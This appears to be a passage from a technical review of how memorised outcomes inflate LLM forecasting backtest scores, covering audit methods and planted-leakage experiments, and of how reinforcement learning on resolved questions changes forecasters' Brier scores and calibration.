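A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve a lot. Let h be the model's honest forecast and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to Y. The new forecast is (1 − w)h + wY, so its distance from the outcome is (1 − w) times the honest distance. The Brier score squares that distance. If b is the honest score, the new score is (1 − w)²b, and the improvement is

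b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²).

For example, a model without leakage might forecast 0.3 for an event that happened, giving a score b of 0.7², or 0.49. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 0.65, and the score falls to 0.35², or 0.1225. This is 75% of the possible improvement.

| Fraction moved (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
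| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A forecast's early movement toward the correct answer improves its score the most, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. A vague impression that a country had a bad year could therefore distort a backtest nearly as much as a memorised answer.

The formula also applies to leaks from search results. When El Lahib and colleagues gave a model pages with major hints or answers, its score improved to 0.108, from 0.242 with clean pages. If every forecast moved the same fraction of the way to the correct answer, that fraction was only about a third.

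The improvement also depends on b, so memory helps most when the outcome was a surprise. Moving an honest forecast of 0.9 halfway to the outcome improves the score by 0.0075, while moving one of 0.3 halfway improves it by 0.3675. Two tests can therefore have very different inflation even if the model remembers the same share of outcomes in each. A test about a year with few surprises might have little inflation even if the model had read about every outcome. Zhang and Stadie conclude that testers shouldn't summarise leakage as an average rate of contaminated questions.

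The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the right answer, but memory can also mislead. GPT-3.5, for example, rated Pfizer's offer for Allergan as bad news, possibly because it recalled that the deal later collapsed. The 75% figure also applies only to the Brier score. On coding problems, where a model either passes or fails, a model that recalls a solution half the time gets half the possible improvement.

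### Two outside comparisons

The first comparison is between scores just before and just after a model's training cutoff. The benefit of recent training data should fade gradually, since the data is almost as useful for the week after the cutoff as for the week before, but memorised outcomes should stop abruptly. So if the score suddenly gets worse at the cutoff, the size of the jump measures the inflation just before it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that the tester knows the cutoff date and that the score would not jump there without leakage. Because a gradual fade should not produce a sudden jump, the abrupt drops that Li and colleagues found at two models' own cutoffs are better evidence of leakage than the overall gap they reported.

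The jump in scores at the training cutoff measures inflation only for questions that resolved near that date, where inflation may be unusually low. People had little time to write about events from the last week before the cutoff, so the model may have seen little about them. The training data may also make the answers to some questions that resolve soon after the cutoff nearly certain, such as who will win an election with lopsided polls. Both effects make the jump smaller. To estimate inflation on questions from two years earlier, the tester has to assume that the trend in leak-free scores after the cutoff also held before it.

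The second comparison, called difference-in-differences, uses another model that has seen none of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.15 on older questions and 0.21 on newer ones, while a model trained before any of them resolved scores 0.19 and 0.23. The second model's score got worse by 0.04 with no leakage, so the tester attributes 0.04 of the tested model's 0.06 difference to recency and harder questions. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated inflation, and the corrected score on the older questions is 0.17.

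The clean model can be weaker overall, because only the changes in score matter. But its honest score must change over time by the same amount as the tested model's would have, and nobody can check this directly because the tested model's honest score on the older questions is unknown. This is a strong assumption because the clean model has an earlier cutoff. If honest scores fall fastest in the first months after a cutoff, as *Are LLMs Prescient?* suggests, the tested model's score may still be falling quickly when the clean model's has levelled off. The tester would then mistake some of this normal decline for leakage. A very weak clean model causes a similar error, since it may do badly on both old and new questions. When Zhang and Stadie replaced their chosen clean model, GPT-5, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for one model rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

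They also asked each question in several wordings and checked whether the model's average forecasts were related to its remaining errors. If a model is well calibrated and remembers nothing, the two should be unrelated. If memory has moved its forecasts partway to the outcomes, high forecasts will still tend to be too low and low ones too high. But language models are usually overconfident, which has the opposite effect, so the tester has to correct for that first. On real questions, the test's result depended on the correction method. The test also fails when a model remembers outcomes perfectly, because no errors remain.

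### Asking the model what it remembers

A tester can also ask the model directly about the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by about 318% the day after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the name and date, the model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up". Across companies, the combined probability of "up" and "down" fell almost to zero for dates after the model's cutoff of December 2023.

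The researchers then checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate when its recall was higher. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in its rating of a headline predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect grew by 0.067 points, about a third of its original size, on company-days when the model's recall was one standard deviation higher. The increase disappeared on headlines from 2024. This is good evidence that memory affected the forecasts, but it doesn't give a corrected score, because the researchers don't know how the model would have rated the same headlines without it.

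Confident answers can also come from a good guess. *Reading or Remembering?* asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in a given quarter and measured how well their answers separated strong quarters from weak ones, with random guessing scoring 0.5. Some models that couldn't have seen most of the outcomes reached about 0.64, apparently because their assumptions about dates and periods happened to fit. Modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of the seven clearly beat a set of models trained only on earlier text. Using 0.5 as the baseline would have overstated how much the modern models remembered.

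This memory made no detectable difference when the researchers fed each model's reading of central-bank statements into a forecast of economic growth. The forecast error was between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller with models that could have known the outcomes than with models that couldn't. But the smallest reduction the test could reliably detect ranged from 8.8% to 13.1%.

### Planting leakage on purpose

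To test their estimators, Zhang and Stadie needed models with known leakage. They began with *Hubble* (2025), a set of paired models built to study memorisation. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other trained on the same text with test questions and answers added a known number of times. They reanalysed the published results for the largest pair (8 billion parameters). Adding a question once raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, adding it 16 times raised accuracy by 21 points, and adding it 256 times raised accuracy by 40 points.

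Those tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, and their questions have no dates, so they can't separate recency from leakage. The leaked material was also the test questions themselves, whereas a forecaster's training data is more likely to contain news reports about the outcome. Zhang and Stadie therefore built their own twin models, using forecasting questions.

The researchers started with the base version of Qwen3.5-35B and an imaginary cutoff of April 2026. They chose 988 questions that had resolved before that date, excluding those the base model already answered confidently and correctly. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 news-style documents about it, written by another language model. One twin trained on documents that stated the outcome, and the other trained on the same documents with the outcome removed. Both also trained on about 95 million tokens of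 Wikipedia text.

The difference between the twins' Brier scores measures the inflation. It was −0.003, effectively zero, for questions with no documents. It rose with every increase in the number of documents, to about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. So a single news report among 95 million tokens had some effect, and the effect of 64 reports was twice the 2024 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

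The partial-recall formula predicted inflation fairly well. The researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts moved, which averaged 0.23 to 0.42 depending on the number of documents. They then sorted the questions into fifths by the clean twin's squared error and predicted the inflation in each. With 64 documents, the actual inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. Across the two largest document counts, the prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten cases. It was too high in the hardest fifth because the forecasts moved less there.

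However, sorting by the clean twin's error puts some questions in the hardest fifth because that twin happened to forecast them badly. The other twin would probably have done better on them even without the leak. The researchers repeated the analysis after sorting by how unsure the crowd was, which doesn't depend on the outcome. With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.068 in the most certain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the least certain third, although the formula predicted that it would more than double from the first to the last. They say their conclusion still holds. I think this result weakens it considerably, because the crowd's uncertainty would not have helped a tester find the most inflated questions before seeing the outcomes.

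The next test was whether someone unaware of the planted documents could have detected them. In the 90 days on either side of the imaginary cutoff, the leaky twin had a jump of 0.052 and the clean twin 0.012. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimate was −0.014. The method located the leak correctly, but the true inflation on the planted questions averaged 0.024, less than half the 0.052 jump.

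Part of the excess arose because about 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky twin learned to favour "no" on every question. This did little harm to its scores before the cutoff, where only about 18% of questions resolved yes, but more afterwards, where about 36% did, and that made the jump larger. The jump therefore reflects the total effect of the contamination around the cutoff, including harm to later forecasts, and can be well above the inflation. In other cases, the side effects could make the jump smaller than the inflation.

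The experiment also doesn't show that the new method beats the old one. Simply comparing scores before and after the cutoff would have worked just as well here, since it gave 0.053 for the leaky twin and 0.001 for the clean one. The clean twin had learned something about recent topics, but not enough to produce the misleading gap seen in the commercial models. A harder test would plant leakage in a model with a strong recency effect and check whether the jump could still distinguish leakage from that effect.

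### Leakage in frontier models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for leakage in commercial and open-weight models, using 1,646 ForecastBench market questions that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. Each model gave one probability per question without searching. For four models, they looked for a jump at the model's own cutoff, relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. For five, they compared questions from before and after July 2025, using GPT-5 as the clean model. A positive estimate suggests leakage. The last column gives the smallest effect each test would detect 80% of the time.

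| Model | Date tested | Estimate | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Own cutoff, March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Own cutoff, April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own cutoff, August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Own cutoff, December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | July 2025 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
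| Kimi K2.6 | July 2025 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2025 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | July 2025 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | July 2025 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of these estimates is significantly positive, but leakage could still be present. Even the most sensitive test would probably miss an inflation of 0.03, which is more than twice the score difference between the agents built on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on BTF-2. Leakage too small for this audit to detect could therefore change which model ranks first in a backtest.

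The July 2025 tests could also miss real inflation. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have been trained on outcomes from before and after July 2025. If memory helped it equally in both periods, the estimate would be zero however large the inflation. The significantly negative results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 also suggest that GPT-5 was a poor match for those models, since leakage that helps a model should make the estimate positive. A mismatch in that direction can hide real leakage. The researchers checked whether each model's advantage over GPT-5 was changing in months whose outcomes neither model could have been trained on. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, they couldn't rule out a trend large enough to hide an inflation of 0.05.

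Li and colleagues reported drops of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which seem hard to reconcile with these results. This audit would probably have detected changes that large, but it tested neither model at its own cutoff. Li and colleagues also took all their questions from Metaculus tournaments. The topics of those questions may have had more news coverage than those of the average prediction market, and so may have been easier to memorise.

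In their audit, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage when they used a better comparison for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before questions resolved, so leaked outcomes can't have affected them. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's new answers to old questions with the live forecasts that two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had made on the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

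The researchers compared average scores over 90 days on each side of the cutoff, so a steep but gradual decline could look like a jump. That doesn't seem to have happened here. GPT-5.5's advantage shrank by only 0.0015 a month after the cutoff, and it would have had to shrink by about 0.026 a month to bring the lower end of the interval down to zero. The result also held with windows of 60 and 120 days, although the estimate varied from 0.087 to 0.061.

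The GPT-5.5 result is still uncertain, partly because only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no model had a cutoff, and some were statistically significant, though even the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval is above all of them. When GPT-5.5 was compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, its jump was only 0.034 and wasn't significant. Those models have cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide part of the effect. I find the evidence that GPT-5.5 benefited from leakage fairly convincing, but the 0.078 jump is a poor guide to how much. In the twin experiment the jump was about double the true inflation, and nobody knows whether the ratio is similar here. No other team appears to have repeated the audit.

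To check the method, Zhang and Stadie applied it to LiveCodeBench, where other researchers had already found signs of leakage. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points at its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points. Neither had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. GPT-4o's result held up when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, while Claude's became marginal. They also tested four newer models with 2024 cutoffs and found no convincing jump in any. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, which ordinary leakage can't explain. The method's main assumption had failed because the comparison models' scores were changing differently over time.

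The LiveCodeBench data also show how hard it is to turn a jump into a corrected score. When the researchers used the trend after GPT-4o's cutoff to estimate its earlier performance without leakage, the correction ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the shape of the curve they fitted and how many months they included. They therefore report only the jump. For testers who can wait for outcomes, they recommend a live test, which needs no correction.

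## What do models learn from training on resolved questions?

Developers also use resolved questions to train forecasters. For a question such as whether a ceasefire will hold, the developer knows the outcome, but nobody can write out the correct reasoning for the model to copy. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues used outcomes to select successful reasoning and trained GPT-4 to imitate it. Most work since 2025 uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes forecasts and training makes it more likely to repeat those that scored well.

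Models trained on resolved questions usually score better than before, and some match much larger models. Some of the improvement comes from better calibration, which developers can also achieve with fewer resources, and several of the published comparisons provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

### The training loop

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a typical version of the training loop:

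1. The model receives a question and news from before the as-of date.
2. It writes several separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a probability at the end. This study used four answers per question, while others use eight.
3. A scoring rule turns each probability into a reward, using the known outcome. This study used the log score, and most others use the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.
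4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

This method is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The adjustment applies to every word of an answer, so it changes the model's reasoning as well as its final number.

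Suppose a model gives forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The table shows how far each forecast's Brier reward is above or below the group average. The fourth column averages the results for the event happening and not happening, weighted 70% and 30%.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
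| 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.018 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.013 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.023 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.018 | +0.46 |

The forecast of 0.7 has the highest average in the fourth column, so training over many questions moves the model towards it. The last column shows the problem with a common variant of the method.

### How noisy is one outcome?

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the correct forecast is 0.7, but on most individual questions this training gives a better reward to 0.9. The reward for 0.9 is 0.08 higher than for 0.7 when the event happens and 0.32 lower when it doesn't. On average, 0.7 is therefore ahead by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

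The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.18 per question, so the standard error over n questions is 0.18/√n. With about 84 questions, a difference of 0.04 equals two standard errors. But about half of all samples of that size would show a smaller difference, and a researcher would need about 165 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A maths problem is much easier to learn from than a forecasting question, because a correct answer always deserves a reward. In forecasting, the model also never gets many copies of the same question, so it has to learn lessons that apply across thousands of different questions, such as that it tends to be too confident about peace talks.

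Standard GRPO makes this problem worse by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.21 when it doesn't. Dividing by it shrinks the large penalty for overconfidence more than the small bonus, so 0.9 becomes the forecast with the highest average reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that with large groups, this division moves the target away from the true probability whenever the spread differs between outcomes. In this example, the target would move from 0.70 to about 0.85. In their experiments, models trained with the division had worse Brier and log scores than models trained without it, but their top answers were right about as often.

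*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overconfidence. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Adding penalties for such text reduced both problems.

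### Results on yes/no questions

Turtel and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. Each prompt included news headlines from before the as-of date. They tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

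The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151. Training closed about two fifths of the gap to the market. Calibration error also fell, from 0.089 to 0.062. Combining forecasts probably explains only a little of the improvement, because a second trained model scored 0.192 without it.

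The researchers also simulated betting on every test question. They bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the trained model's forecast, paying the last quoted price plus one cent. The bets cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52, or 12%, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%.

A forecaster can make money this way despite a worse Brier score than the market, because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. If the market price is 0.6, the model's forecast is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.7, the model's bet is good even though its forecast is less accurate than the price. But even the untrained model made a profit, so the profit isn't clear evidence of what training added. If the market prices were right on average, luck alone would give the total profit a standard deviation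 of about $14. The $52 profit is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the $13 lead over o1 could be. The simulation also assumes that someone would have traded at the last quoted price, which can be old in a market with little trading.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions, whose outcomes a separate language model determined from later news. On 293 Metaculus questions, Qwen3-32B's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large and had no such training, scored 0.211. The improvement on 500 generated questions was smaller, from 0.243 to 0.198.

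The untrained Qwen3-32B had a lot of room to improve, since it did barely better than answering 50% to everything. The researchers state that all the training events resolved after the model's cutoff, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* points out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its developer released it in April 2025, and the test forecasts begin in February 2025, so the model could have seen some early outcomes. Its poor score before training suggests that it didn't remember many.

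Training can also help a larger model that starts out stronger. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic's research agents had already gathered background for each question. The model used a mix of probability curves to describe when the event might happen, and the system calculated from them the chance of it happening before the deadline.

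Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The tournament uses a log score, scaled so that always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on every question. Without background research and probability tools, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the score the untrained model got with them.

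The Thinking Machines post also reports that the best combination of models gives the trained model 40% of the weight. That may exaggerate the trained model's value, because Mantic chose the weights using the same test questions it used to measure the result. A more serious problem is that the training questions cover the months of the test.

### Open-ended questions

On a yes/no question, a model with bad reasoning still has a good chance of picking the right side, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore used questions with no list of options, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. DeepSeek-v3 wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and a second model checked them and kept at most one per article.

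More than 40% of the questions selected at that stage contained the answer in their text, despite instructions to avoid this. Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting when trained on questions with these leaks, but improved when the leaks were removed. The final set has 52,183 questions.

The researchers also had to change the reward. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. An adapted Brier score gives it 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the model does best by reporting q = p, which scores p² on average. On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, that average is only 0.0025, barely above the zero it gets for answering "Unknown" with q = 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

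The researchers added one point for each right answer to encourage guesses. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting q honestly still scores best, but the 5% guess now earns an expected 0.0525 points. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose. Rewarding only right answers made the model so overconfident that its adapted Brier score fell below zero.

The final model, OpenForecaster8B, was also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, though these questions are still very hard for a model of its size. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so what the model learned depended partly on the question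 format.

After training, the model's confidence also matched its accuracy better on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning instead of forecasting. The evidence that its forecasts became more consistent with each other is weaker. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The appendix also shows that the model got worse at making its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

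In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues applied the same training recipe to another model, GLM-4.5-Air, with mixed results. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX. (Both scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.) The intervals around the two Forecast-Dojo scores overlap, so the worse result could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that the recipe gives the model its articles during training, so it never practises searching. After training, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

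### Training the search as well as the forecast

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions and had it look for its own evidence during training. For each question, the model could make up to three web searches, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to block later information.

The researchers report that the trained model beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 test questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and the crowd scored 0.189. Because the researchers gave missing forecasts a score of 0.25, a model that answered no questions would have beaten all five models.

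The lead over Opus is also far too small to distinguish from chance. Judging by the margin of error for two leading agents on BTF-2, a comparison on only 265 questions would have a margin of about 0.022, ten times the lead.

The test was hard partly because the researchers removed questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. The agents also had little evidence. For example, they had to forecast whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Two of Opus's three searches returned nothing, and it answered 35%. The trained model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, then found an April 2026 article about nuclear talks. Its estimate jumped from 8% to 75% before it settled on 20%. The crowd's estimate was 11%, and no meeting took place.

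The clearest improvements from training were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Search attempts also fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, mostly because the model stopped repeating searches that had failed.

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the agents in these tests. When they showed it, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the crowd. The worst model with the price did better than the best model without it. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, but the 35-billion-parameter model's by only about 0.04, both before and after training.

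These differences imply that, if shown the market price, the trained model would have scored about 0.21 and Opus about 0.19 or 0.20, so their order would probably reverse. Hiding the price makes sense when the aim is to measure research skill. But someone who wants the best forecast on a question with an active market would show the agent the price, and then the training would matter much less.

*AlphaBet* provides better evidence that training a model's search can improve its forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Forecast-Dojo. The model forecast each event as of several dates, and these forecasts were all scored against the same outcome. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on only one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The extra dates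 helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

To find out what had improved, the researchers saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then had different models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from using the evidence better rather than finding better articles. Even with no articles, the trained model scored 0.035 better.

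### Can training questions give away the test answers?

One question can reveal the answer to another. In Autocast, for example, a training question about President Biden's stimulus bill could have revealed the answer to a test question about who would win the 2020 election.

Training can also reveal broader trends. If a model gets high rewards for predicting tariff increases throughout the autumn of 2025, it may learn that tariffs rose that year, which would help it on questions from the spring. This can happen even if no single training question gives away a test answer.

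Mantic's design allows both kinds of leakage because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The Thinking Machines post says that the outcomes were unknown to the model before training, but it describes no check on what the model learned from later training questions. Mantic could have avoided the problem by training only on questions that resolved before the test began.

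The effect of leakage may be small. A yes/no outcome contains very little information, and when Zhang and Stadie trained a model on one news report per question that stated the answer, its score improved by only about 0.01. Studies with stricter splits also found that training helps, so leakage probably doesn't explain Mantic's whole gain. Its slight lead over frontier models is more doubtful. Mantic chose rivals with cutoffs before the tournament, so only its own model had learned from later events, and even a small advantage from this could account for the lead.

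The other studies separate training from testing in different ways.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Training outcomes from after a test forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | All resolved before the first test forecast | All forecasts made later | None |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | Events closed by end of February 2026 | Forecasts from March 2026 | None |
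| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Events up to April 2025 | Resolved May to August 2025, with news up to a month before | Up to about a month |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Forecasts up to 30 January 2025 | Forecasts from 1 February 2025 | Up to several weeks |
| Afifi and colleagues | All resolved before any test question did | Forecasts made 7 to 90 days before resolution | Up to about 90 days |
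| Thinking Machines | August 2024 to December 2025 | April to June 2025 | At least six months |

To be safe, developers should make sure that every training outcome was known before the first test forecast. Forecast-Dojo does this by splitting whole events by time. Ye and colleagues put an event in the training or test set only if it opened and closed in that set's period. *Do Your Own Research* shows that sorting questions by resolution date alone isn't enough, because a test question can resolve after all the training questions even though its as-of date is three months earlier.

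The same leakage can occur within the training set. If the developer sorts the questions by resolution date, the model reaches a question posed on 1 March and resolved on 30 May after training on outcomes from March, April and May. In a set like Mantic's, with about 590 questions a month, that would be nearly 1,800 outcomes that no forecaster had on 1 March. Sorting by as-of date doesn't solve this, since a question posed in February would still come first but might resolve in April.

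Sorting works well for questions that resolve within a day, because the overlap is only a day. For a longer question, such as one that opens on 1 March and resolves on 30 May, the developer would have to record the model's forecasts on 1 March and wait until the training reaches 30 May before using them. By then the model would have changed a lot, and this kind of training works best on forecasts from the current version.

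If all the test questions come later, this overlap doesn't give away their answers, but it can reward the model for using knowledge it won't have in real forecasting. It isn't clear that this does much harm. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compared training on questions in date order with training in random order, and found no notable difference in performance on later questions.

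In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues also used each question only once. They report that repeated passes cause severe overfitting. On a second pass, the model has already learned from the outcome and can earn a high reward by remembering it. A single pass prevents the model from recalling a question's own outcome, but not from using what it learned from related questions. It also limits how much the model can learn. Afifi and colleagues got only 33 updates from one pass. Repetition isn't always harmful, since OpenForecaster8B made five passes over its training questions and still improved on later questions. Its training set was about five times as large as the set of 10,000 Polymarket questions, so individual answers may have been harder to memorise.

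### Better calibration, or better at telling events apart?

A model can improve its Brier score by calibrating its probabilities better or by getting better at telling which events are more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions using five different rewards and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved yes.

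The table gives results for three of the rewards. The third, Beta(8,8), gives most weight to errors near 50%. The last column measures how well the model ranks events. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
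| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with the Brier or log reward cut the calibration error by half or more but only slightly improved the model's ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones. The trained models also gave many more low probabilities, which suggests they learned that most questions of this kind resolve no, as 73% of the training questions did. That knowledge would help on similar questions but could hurt on a set with a different base rate.

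All five rewards favour honest probabilities in theory, but they produced models with different strengths. A statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that the Brier-trained model used information better, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation. The main comparison used only one training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score depended on the seed, but the two models' relative strengths stayed the same.

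Other studies found clearer improvements in telling events apart. In *AlphaBet*, GLM-4.5-Air's top answer was right 8.9 percentage points more often after training. Better calibration alone wouldn't do that, because raising or lowering a model's confidence doesn't change which answer it ranks first. GLM-4.5-Air started out fairly weak, doing only slightly better than giving every option the same probability, so it may have had more to learn.

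This distinction matters because developers can often fix calibration without retraining the model. For example, if events that the model gives an 80% chance have happened only 65% of the time, they can lower its new 80% forecasts to 65%. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a more flexible correction that also uses the text and that outperformed training a model specifically for forecasting. A fair test of reinforcement learning would therefore compare the trained model with an untrained one whose forecasts had been corrected. The main comparisons in these studies use the untrained model's raw forecasts.

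Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities has limits, however. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two well-calibrated forecasters with Brier scores of 0 and 0.25, and no adjustment of the second forecaster's probabilities would let it match the first.

### When training makes calibration worse

Most of these studies found better calibration after training, but Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on outcomes makes calibration worse in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model based on which team won did not work. They attribute this to the noise in a single outcome and to damage the training did to the model's written reasoning.

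The researchers replaced the outcome of each game with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also kept the training from altering the model's reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by leaving the reasoning out of the update. After both changes, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

The first change removes most of the noise. If teams in a given position win 70% of the time, the reward is based on the squared distance from 0.7, so a forecast of 0.7 beats 0.9 by 0.04 every time, and it no longer takes 84 questions to tell the two apart. But this requires many similar cases to average over, and while football has thousands of plays, very few ceasefire talks are comparable.

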